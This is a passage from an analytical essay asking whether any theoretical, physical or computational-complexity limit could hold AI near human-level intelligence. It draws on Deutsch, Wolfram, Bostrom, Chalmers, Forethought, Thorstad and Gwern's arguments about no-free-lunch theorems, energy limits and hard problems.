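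People already differ greatly in what they can do. Patel pointed out that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on an adult literacy survey, and can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. When he asked whether they could have invented Deutsch's quantum algorithms, Deutsch answered that nothing in their hardware prevents it, except in cases of brain damage. They would have to learn a culture they didn't grow up in, much as his own relatives had to learn new languages when they were forced to migrate. Patel thought hardware mattered more, and cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Whichever of them is right about the cause, universal explainers can differ this much, and Deutsch's argument gives no reason why an AI couldn't be as far ahead of him as he is ahead of other people.

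### Wolfram's equivalence principle

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram proposes an even broader equivalence, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He claims that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that isn't obviously simple reaches it. His main evidence is that he found universality in practically every kind of system he studied, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour according to simple rules. He expects human thinking to rest on rather simple computational processes as well, so he applies the principle to it too.

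If the principle is true, human brains are at the top level of computation, but so are many other systems, probably including turbulent streams. A system can therefore probably be at that level without being able to discover physics.

Wolfram also distinguishes between processes that have shortcuts and processes that don't. A formula gives the position of an idealised planet a million years from now without working through the years in between. Wolfram calls such a process computationally reducible. Some of his cellular automata just repeat a pattern, so they are reducible too. He gives another whose outcome one can apparently find only by tracing every step, which makes it computationally irreducible. Wolfram argues that no method can always find shortcuts, because a universal system can emulate any other system, including one used to predict it. A predictor that always finished first would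 therefore have to run faster than itself.

Irreducibility affects every mind, but it doesn't make all minds equal. When a computation has no shortcut, whoever performs the steps fastest gets the answer first, and computers perform them billions of times faster than people do. One mind may also find more shortcuts than another in the computations that have them.

Wolfram himself thinks a mind could be beyond ours. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he explains that brains can cope with a computationally irreducible world because it contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let them predict outcomes without working through every step. Science advances by finding more of these pockets, and he expects that a bigger brain could keep track of more of them at once and so understand more. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, while present neural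 networks can form millions of internal concepts, most of them unnamed. A bigger brain might also connect ideas from specialities that no single person has time to learn. Wolfram compares a person listening to such a mind to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch".

Stephen Wolfram says it is "pretty clear" that our minds are not at the top of what is possible. This is compatible with his equivalence principle, which concerns computation in general, because brains do only some kinds of computation well. He doesn't think a bigger brain would overcome every limit, since some forms of pure abstraction may be beyond anything that works like a brain. In his experience, most difficult ideas turn out to involve familiar patterns of reasoning once one has learned them, and he expects that a bigger brain could give us rough explanations.

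### An AI model by hand

A person could in principle do whatever an AI does by working through its calculations by hand, but this can take far longer than a lifetime. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model with 100 billion parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations in total. A person who did one operation per second without stopping would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token. An answer of 100 tokens would take about twice as long as our species has existed.

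Universality guarantees only that the person would eventually reach the same answer as the model. But a human lifetime is about 2.5 billion seconds, so nobody could get much more than one per cent of the way through the first token. Deutsch conceded a similar point to Patel about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. He said there are many instances of it that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

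Memory is a problem too. If the person wrote the model's parameters on paper at a thousand to a page, the stack would be about ten kilometres high. The paper is essential because adults can hold only about five to seven items in working memory, according to Wolfram. Most people learn long multiplication at school, but hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head. Strictly speaking, the universal system is the person together with an unlimited supply of paper.

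Even with unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out all of the model's arithmetic without understanding it. They would see only numbers, and might not know whether the answer was about physics or cooking. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a similar case, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't produce understanding. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even if the person doesn't. On either view, the person can perform every step without understanding the conversation.

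Deutsch's claim is about explanations, which can be much shorter than the processes they explain. We can understand why a kettle boils without tracking every molecule. An AI could therefore do an enormous amount of computing to find something it could teach us in an afternoon. Other ideas may take much longer to learn. At 50 pages a day, the 250,000-page English version of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take almost 14 years to read. Mathematicians may find a much shorter version, since they usually break long arguments into parts that people can grasp one at a time. But universality doesn't guarantee that every important idea comes in parts small enough for us.

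### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about the same question in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis described brains and AI models as "approximate Turing Machines" that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

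They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

LeCun returned to the subject in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), written with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues. They think it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately universal, but argue that the question hardly matters, because limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but he is good only by human standards, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

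LeCun and Hassabis were largely answering different questions: Hassabis described what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun described what it can do with the resources it has. Neither answer puts a ceiling just above us. If people are specialised, a machine has plenty of room to do better outside their speciality, and Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that exceeds humans at everything important humans can do. If people are general in Hassabis's sense, so are AI models, and the outcome depends on which has more time, memory and data, and uses them better. In Deutsch's terms, a chess program's only advantages over Carlsen may be speed and memory, yet he has no realistic chance against the best programs.

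### No free lunch

Both sides of this dispute cited the no-free-lunch theorem. Hassabis accepted that it forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, while Goldfeder and colleagues used it to argue that no AI could do well at every computable task. The theorem can seem to put all learners on the same level, because it implies that they are equally good on average.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem by counting. Suppose an unknown rule gives one of *k* answers to each of *n* questions, and a learner has seen the answers to *m* of them. Exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit what the learner has seen, and each possible answer to a new question is correct under an equal share of these rules. Averaged over all of them, every method of guessing is therefore right about a new question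 one time in *k*.

In their example there are 19 questions and 19 possible answers, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner finds out that the answer to question 4 is 4, to question 8 is 8, and to question 11 is 11. Some 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations. They divide equally among the 19 possible answers to question 0, with about 15 quintillion for each, although most people would guess that the answer is 0.

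The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures in which every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures face one question, and only those that answer correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered all three questions correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Evolution can't produce good learners from such a population, and past experience of learning doesn't help either, because deciding how to learn is itself a learning problem.

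Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a similar example about science. A scientist who tries several methods on data held back for testing and chooses the one that predicts best is also a learning algorithm. A colleague who chose the method that predicts *worst* would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

On this average, the best human scientist, the best AI and someone rolling a 19-sided die are all equal. If that put AI at our level, it would put the die there too. The equality disappears when the more common problems suit one learner's methods better than another's. Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, says they should not be read as claiming that all problems are equally likely in the real world. If all rules were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the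 real world favours rules that simple mechanisms can compute, because even molecules in the primordial soup may have been able to form simple computing machines. With such regularities, some learners can do far better than others, though Wolpert warns that we can't tell which without knowing the regularities.

If people learn by an algorithm, a related result implies that human learning is not the best possible. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes how, for every learning algorithm, there is another that does well in every situation where the first does, and in some others. Legg proved something similar about programs that predict sequences.

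Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That is a good objection to an AI that excels at everything computable, but superintelligence only requires greatly exceeding people at nearly all cognitive work. An AI could do that and still be hopeless at almost all of the 288 quintillion rules, as we are.

### Faster, more numerous or better

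Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

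Deutsch's argument allows for speed and collective superintelligence, since they require only more speed, more memory and more minds. It conflicts with quality superintelligence only if that means having thoughts that people could never have, whatever they added to their brains. A mind could have the same range of possible thoughts as ours and still be far smarter, because it chose better problems, noticed more connections and made fewer mistakes.

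In 1993 Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster, and he expected stronger kinds. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers. But weak superhumanity would already refute the ceiling claim, since a mathematician running at ten thousand times human speed would get through a 40-year career in about a day and a half.

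Deutsch expects people to keep up by using the same technology. That may be hard, and Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, and digital electronics is about a million times faster. An external computer doesn't solve the problem if it does the thinking itself. A chess player who copies a program's moves will play as well as the program, but only because the program is choosing the moves. If people could speed up their brains a thousandfold, they would be far beyond everyone alive today, so the human level would not be a natural stopping point for them either.

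Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after first building something better. He argues that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as all three forms of superintelligence, if people can eventually build one of them. Deutsch may therefore be right that nothing is permanently beyond us, but a superintelligence could still solve in a week problems that would take unaided people a million years.

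## What would a bound have to be like to hold AI near human level?

Neither the halting theorem nor the equivalence of universal computers stops one reasoner from being far ahead of another. Some other limit might still do so. To hold AI near the human level, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. It limits a quantity in which reasoners differ.
2. The value of the limit is close to the best human performance.
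3. It holds whatever hardware, speed and memory a reasoner has, and however many copies of it are running.
4. It covers most of the work that matters.

### Why it takes all four

There are infinitely many prime numbers, so nobody can finish listing them. A child who has got as far as 7 and a computer that has listed a trillion primes both have unfinished lists, but that doesn't restrict how much longer one list can be than the other. Only a limit on something that varies, such as the length of the list, could do that.

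To hold AI near human level, a limit would also have to be only slightly above that level. The speed of light limits something that varies, and no vehicle can exceed it, whatever its engine. But it is about 25 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinters, so it has never kept a car or an aeroplane close to running pace.

Next, suppose that no mind could have better ideas than the best human minds. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to critics of his case for superintelligence, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Hundreds of minds like those physicists', running almost 160 million times as fast, could do this without having better ideas. Chalmers thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

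A limit on the quality of ideas would therefore have to come with limits on speed and numbers, where machines have a large advantage. Every new person has to start learning from the beginning, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that an AI can be copied with everything it has learned, and that the copies can keep sharing what each of them learns.

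Noughts and crosses has a limit that meets the first three conditions, since players differ but a careful adult already plays as well as any computer can. But it is only one game, and holding AI near human level in general would require similar limits in science, engineering, medicine and most other work that people care about. These limits could have different causes, but each would have to lie close to what people can already do.

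### What undecidability lacks

Undecidability meets only the third condition. It holds for every program, whatever machine runs it.

A limit shared by all computers doesn't limit anything in which reasoners differ. Chalmers makes this point in answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that machines restricted to what a Turing machine can compute could never produce superintelligence. If human brains have that restriction, then so do the brains of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, which differ greatly in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the range possible under that limit.

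We can define a quantity that varies between reasoners, such as the largest size of Turing machine at which a reasoner has worked out whether each machine halts, but the halting theorem doesn't determine how high that quantity can go.

Most work also doesn't require what the theorem rules out, a method that is right in every possible case. A programmer usually wants to know whether one particular program stops, and can rewrite it if the answer is unclear. An engineer can choose a bridge design whose behaviour is easy to calculate.

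### Would a limit near humans be a coincidence?

A limit that follows from mathematics or physics would have the same value if humans had never existed. Human ability is a product of our evolutionary history. If the limit and human ability are unrelated, they would be close only by coincidence.

Chalmers considers the space of possible computations so vast that he would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to its limits, though he admits he has no conclusive argument that minds far beyond ours are possible. Drew McDermott, one of the critics he is answering, doubted that superintelligence is possible, but agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible level.

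Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and says we filled that role because we got there first, not because we are the best suited to it. Civilisations develop over thousands of years, too short a time for evolution to improve brains much, so the first species to start one will probably have brains that are only just good enough. In that case, we are near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation, and the top can be close to us only if the whole range is narrow.

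Extra intelligence has biological drawbacks that could explain why evolution didn't make us cleverer. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes several of them. A larger brain needs more energy and has more heat to get rid of, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to improve thinking, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Signals would also take longer to travel between distant areas of a bigger brain.

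These constraints may well explain why our brains are no better than they are. They lie close to human performance because they are constraints on human bodies. They don't apply to machines, which have no skulls and are not born.

There is also little sign that improvements to brains stop being useful near our level. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees'. Fairly small changes in volume and wiring seem to have produced an enormous difference in technology. Culture accounts for much of that difference, but chimpanzees have never been able to build a culture like ours.

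### Who has the burden of proof?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He argues that intelligence is probably finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are. He then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" and suggests that we may already be at the maximum or only a short distance below it. He thinks people who expect superintelligence assume, without evidence, that there is room for it.

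Kelly is right that intelligence probably has a limit, and that anyone who predicts superintelligence needs evidence. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell us where it is, as his own example of speed shows. If we had no evidence about its location, we should consider a very wide range of possibilities, and "just above the best humans" would be a small part of it. Anyone who claims the limit is there needs evidence too. In some fields, such as chess, we already know the limit is higher than that.

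Kelly also argues that intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking rather than a single quantity. He points out that a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. He accepts that machines will exceed us at many kinds of thinking, but expects no single machine to do everything better than we do, because every design involves trade-offs.

If there are many kinds of thinking, a general ceiling would require more coincidences, because each kind that matters would need its own limit close to human performance. The trade-offs are real, but they are tightest for a system of fixed size. A machine can grow, or it can contain many specialised systems and switch between them. *There are no free lunches* adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, contrary to what Kelly's trade-offs would suggest. Our brains also had to evolve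 for finding mates, fighting off disease and getting on with the group, whereas an AI's designers can give up those abilities in exchange for better reasoning.

Some limits would lie near human level without any coincidence because they would depend on human ability. For example, if people could never build anything that reasons better than they do, AI would stall near our level because we build it. That would be a limit on what people can build, and it needs separate evidence. The limits set by physics don't depend on human ability.

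### The brain and the limits of physics

Physical limits meet three of the conditions. They restrict quantities in which reasoners differ, such as speed and memory, they apply to any hardware, and they constrain all thinking in the physical world. The remaining question is whether they are anywhere near human level.

The best-known limit concerns energy. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This happens because, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Information erased from a computer's memory therefore has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

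At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer using the same power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or perform about 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

To compare this with a brain, we need to know how much computing it would take to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, with help from more than 30 experts. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between them. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross these connections every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the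 brain's abilities, given the right software. The ideal 20-watt computer could do a million times as many operations per second.

That factor of a million is very uncertain. Carlsmith estimated a less than 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second, in which case the ideal computer would have no advantage. On the other hand, Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, where the inputs can be recovered from the outputs, so a computer could in principle use less energy than the limit suggests.

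Experts also disagree about how efficient brains are. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thought it reasonable to presume that evolution has made the brain very efficient, because it uses so much energy. He added that we know too little about how the brain computes even to state the problem precisely. Jacob Cannell has argued that brains are close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offered money to people who would check his technical claims, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects his analysis.

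Even if Cannell is right, a limit on how much thinking can be done per joule doesn't put a ceiling near the human level, because it doesn't limit how many joules can be used. The brain's twenty watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors had to find by hunting and gathering, while a computer can use as much power as its owners can buy.

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. A system with an average energy of *E* joules can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (*E* = *mc*²), so Lloyd calculates that it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

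Lloyd says there is no guarantee that engineers will ever reach these limits, and almost all the energy in an ordinary computer is locked up in the mass of its particles. But a one-kilogram computer 10²⁵ times slower than Lloyd's limit would still be about 50 billion times as fast as a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Signals in the brain are also slow, travelling along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less. Light is about 2.5 million times as fast. Bostrom calculated how large a system can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second. The limit is about 0.11 cubic metres with nerve fibres, or a ball some 60 centimetres across, and about the size of a dwarf planet with light.

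Transistors also switch far faster than neurons fire. A machine could think about 10,000 times as fast as a person even if it needed a thousand steps in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The estimate describes what transistor speed allows, not how fast any existing AI thinks.

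### Could the power supply hold AI near human level?

A more practical argument for a ceiling is also about energy. Its premises are that computers are much less efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a whole population of brains, because people achieve most things as societies rather than individuals. The conclusion is that a superintelligence might need more electricity than a country can produce.

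A population of people is a fair standard. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. But a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, and AI companies are already investing in sites of that size. All human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, equal to roughly a twentieth of the world's electricity use.

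Computers are also more efficient than the argument assumes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the chips of that time at about 10¹³ operations per joule. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10¹³, which is only five times better. If a gigawatt data centre used all its power to run such chips, they could perform 10²² operations per second, equal to ten million of these brains. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations per second, the figure falls to 100,000 brains. Cooling and idle time would reduce these numbers further, and having enough hardware doesn't mean anyone has the right software. Still, the power supply alone doesn't hold AI near the level of one brain, or of a large research field.

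Simulating a brain in full biological detail would take vastly more power, but an AI doesn't have to do that to match the brain's results.

An energy ceiling of this kind also fails the condition that the limit must hold for all hardware. If electricity ran out just as machines reached human level, better chips or more power stations would raise the ceiling.

### How much room is left?

Forethought, a research group, has made what it calls rough estimates of how far AI could go before physical limits stop it. It measures the distance in effective compute, which counts software improvements as extra hardware. If new software gets the same result with half as many operations, effective compute doubles.

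If each chip operation erases about ten bits, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as 2025 chips could perform. Current types of chip might become only about 200 times as efficient, so most of this gain would need new technology.

Forethought bases its estimate for the number of chips on the electricity AI chips use, which it puts at 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's total. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow 300,000 times as much computing. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

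The estimate for software is more speculative. Forethought assumes that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently, which shows that software could improve at least that much. Forethought also argues that the brain is far from the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. It therefore allows for a further improvement by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, and settles on about 10¹² in total.

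Multiplying the three estimates gives a factor of about 10²³ on Earth alone. The software estimate is open to doubt because it depends on a guess about a future model and treats operations in brains and computers as equivalent. Even without it, better chips and more of them would give a factor of about 10¹¹.

These limits could still matter within a few decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, thanks to better chips, more investment and more efficient software. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10²³ in 23 years. They don't assume growth will continue that long, but they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting groups of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute to determine where AI levels off.

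Other physical limits concern the world that a reasoner is trying to understand. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things or economies happen in real time, unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without many experiments. If a medical trial has to follow its patients for five years, a superintelligence will have to wait five years for the results.

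This could slow AI down considerably in some sciences, but it slows people down as well. One researcher can still choose better experiments than another, run more of them at once and learn more from the same data. Learning from data also has a theoretical maximum, which an ideal learner called AIXI reaches on average across all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody has shown that people come close to it.

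Effective compute is not the same as ability, however. If every further gain in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before, a factor of 10²³ allows only 23 such gains. How far those gains would take AI beyond humans depends on how quickly problems become harder.

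## Does the difficulty of hard problems hold AI near human level?

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even an enormous increase in computing power makes little difference. Computational complexity theory studies how many steps it takes to solve a problem, and its limits come closer than undecidability to supporting the claim of a ceiling just above humans. They restrict the size of the problems a reasoner can solve in the time it has, which varies between reasoners, and they apply to every ordinary computer. They could therefore meet two of the four conditions for a bound near human level. It is much less clear that they lie close to what people can do or cover most of the work that matters.

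### P, NP and the worst case

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of a Facebook employee whose boss wants a group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. The employee has the full list of who is friends with whom. Checking a suggested group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is far harder, because there are too many possible groups to try them all and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

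The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems where every yes answer has evidence, such as the list of 300 names, that a program can check within the same kind of limit. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same or, roughly, whether we can always find a solution quickly if we can recognise one quickly.

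Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, which means a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. They include finding large groups of mutual friends, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and deciding whether a salesman can visit a set of cities within a given distance.

These classes describe the worst case, which is how the number of steps a method needs for the hardest instance of each size grows as the size increases without limit. A method can be very slow by this standard and still be fast on nearly every instance people want to solve.

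### What a thousand times more computing buys

According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities. A computer that can perform 10¹⁵ steps can therefore guarantee the shortest route through about 50 cities. A thousand times as much computing raises that to about 60, because each extra city doubles the work and a thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings.

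If a problem takes *n*² steps instead, the first computer can solve instances of size 32 million, and the second can solve instances of size one billion. The increase in computing that added only ten to the solvable size in the previous case multiplies it by 32 here.

Exponential growth in the number of steps a problem requires also shrinks the difference between people and machines. Suppose a person performs one step per second for 30 years, while a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps per second for a year. The machine takes about 33 million billion times as many steps, but can solve the problem for only about 85 cities, compared with 30 for the person. If all cognitive work were like this, even vastly more powerful machines might be only a few times as capable as we are.

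### Naam's 70 per cent

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to the design of AI, in posts that Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. Naam pointed out that computational chemistry is still hard, although a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s. The computing that even the fastest methods need grows with the square of the size of the problem. If designing intelligence is like that, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

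The 70% seems to come from a square root. If an intelligence of *N* takes *N*² units of work to design, doubling the work multiplies the result by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But this assumes that the team could design only something as intelligent as itself, while in Naam's example it had built an AI twice as intelligent. If the team's intelligence is 1, designing that AI took four units of work. The AI can do eight in the same time, which is enough to design an intelligence of about 2.83. Its successor would therefore be about 41% more intelligent than the AI itself, rather than 30% less.

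Naam is right that the gains shrink under these assumptions. The next generations reach about 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. But the square law alone doesn't determine that limit. If the team's first AI is *c* times as intelligent as the team, the series approaches *c*², which is 1.21 if *c* is 1.1 and 100 if *c* is 10. The ceiling would be just above humans only if *c* were close to 1, and complexity classes leave out constants such as *c*.

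The series also levels off only because every generation has the same time and hardware. Gwern points out that an AI could copy itself to produce a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort, and that it could obtain more computers. Growth could eventually stop and still leave AI far above our level.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion from historical evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which disputes that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014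 only because companies put in far more labour and money, as research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the easiest discoveries come first, whoever is looking.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

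Thorstad's third argument is closest to complexity theory. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

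These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively, but steady linear gains are enough to pass people and keep going, as they were in chess. Whether gains are linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Elo scale, which is the usual measure of chess performance, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the opponent's, and a player with an 800-point lead has one a hundred times the opponent's. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's by the same factor every year.

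Thorstad says that declining research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He argues against the claim that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude. An AI could fall far short of that much growth and still greatly exceed the best humans.

Brains seem to have diminishing returns too. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without being 11 times as good at anything obvious, and that a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet people can still do things that cats can't, such as travel to the moon.

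### Ways round a hard problem

Some writers argue that hard problems will keep AI weak, but don't discuss how AI might improve itself. Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that people are surrounded by problems no one can solve efficiently, and that these problems would limit any AI too. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, thought that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work.

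Myhrvold called chess and Go AI's most impressive successes so far. Gwern replied that these games are also computationally hard, and that machines already beat everyone at them. AI has since surpassed people in parts of mathematics too. However, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI behind OpenAI's October results solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

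According to Gwern, the argument for weak AI works only if most important tasks are hard in the complexity-theory sense, the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and this slight advantage has little value, even in the long run. Gwern disputes all three premises.

Most tasks don't involve the worst case. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, though a method that took 2^*n* steps for *n* cities would need a number of steps with more than 25,000 digits. Real maps have regularities that good programs exploit, and programs for NP-complete problems now routinely help check software and plan deliveries.

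Complexity theorists have long known about such exceptions, and one theorist objected that Gwern makes too much of them. Many natural problems are also hard in practice, such as scheduling an airline's flights to earn the most revenue. A computer the size of the galaxy might be unable to work out who would win from a random Go position if both sides played perfectly. But the critic accepted that an AI doesn't have to solve Go to easily beat every human player. The objection therefore shows that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, which is a much weaker claim than that AI can't rise far above human level.

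An approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. That difference would matter little to a delivery company.

But approximation can be hard too. Suppose you want to choose as few people as possible from a social network so that every friendship includes at least one of them. An easy way to stay within twice the minimum is to keep picking a friendship you haven't covered yet and choose both friends. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) gives this problem, called vertex cover, as one where doing better appeared to be extremely hard. The evidence was the unique games conjecture, which was then unproved. OpenAI's October results included a proof of it. So if P is not equal to NP, no fast method can guarantee to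 stay within 1.9 times the minimum on every network. This is still a worst-case limit, but it means that approximation can't always avoid worst-case difficulty.

Gwern next replies that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as whether a step takes a second or a billionth of a second. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. If running time grows as *n*², a program a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time. If it grows as 2^*n*, the same speed-up adds only about 20 to *n*, so this reply is weakest for the problems that worried Naam.

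An AI can also choose a different problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann about predicting stable processes and controlling unstable ones. This doesn't always work, because sometimes an opponent chooses the problem. Cryptographers design codes that nobody can break in a reasonable time, and a superintelligence might not break them either. Intelligence agencies often get around such codes by stealing the key or hacking the computer where somebody reads the message.

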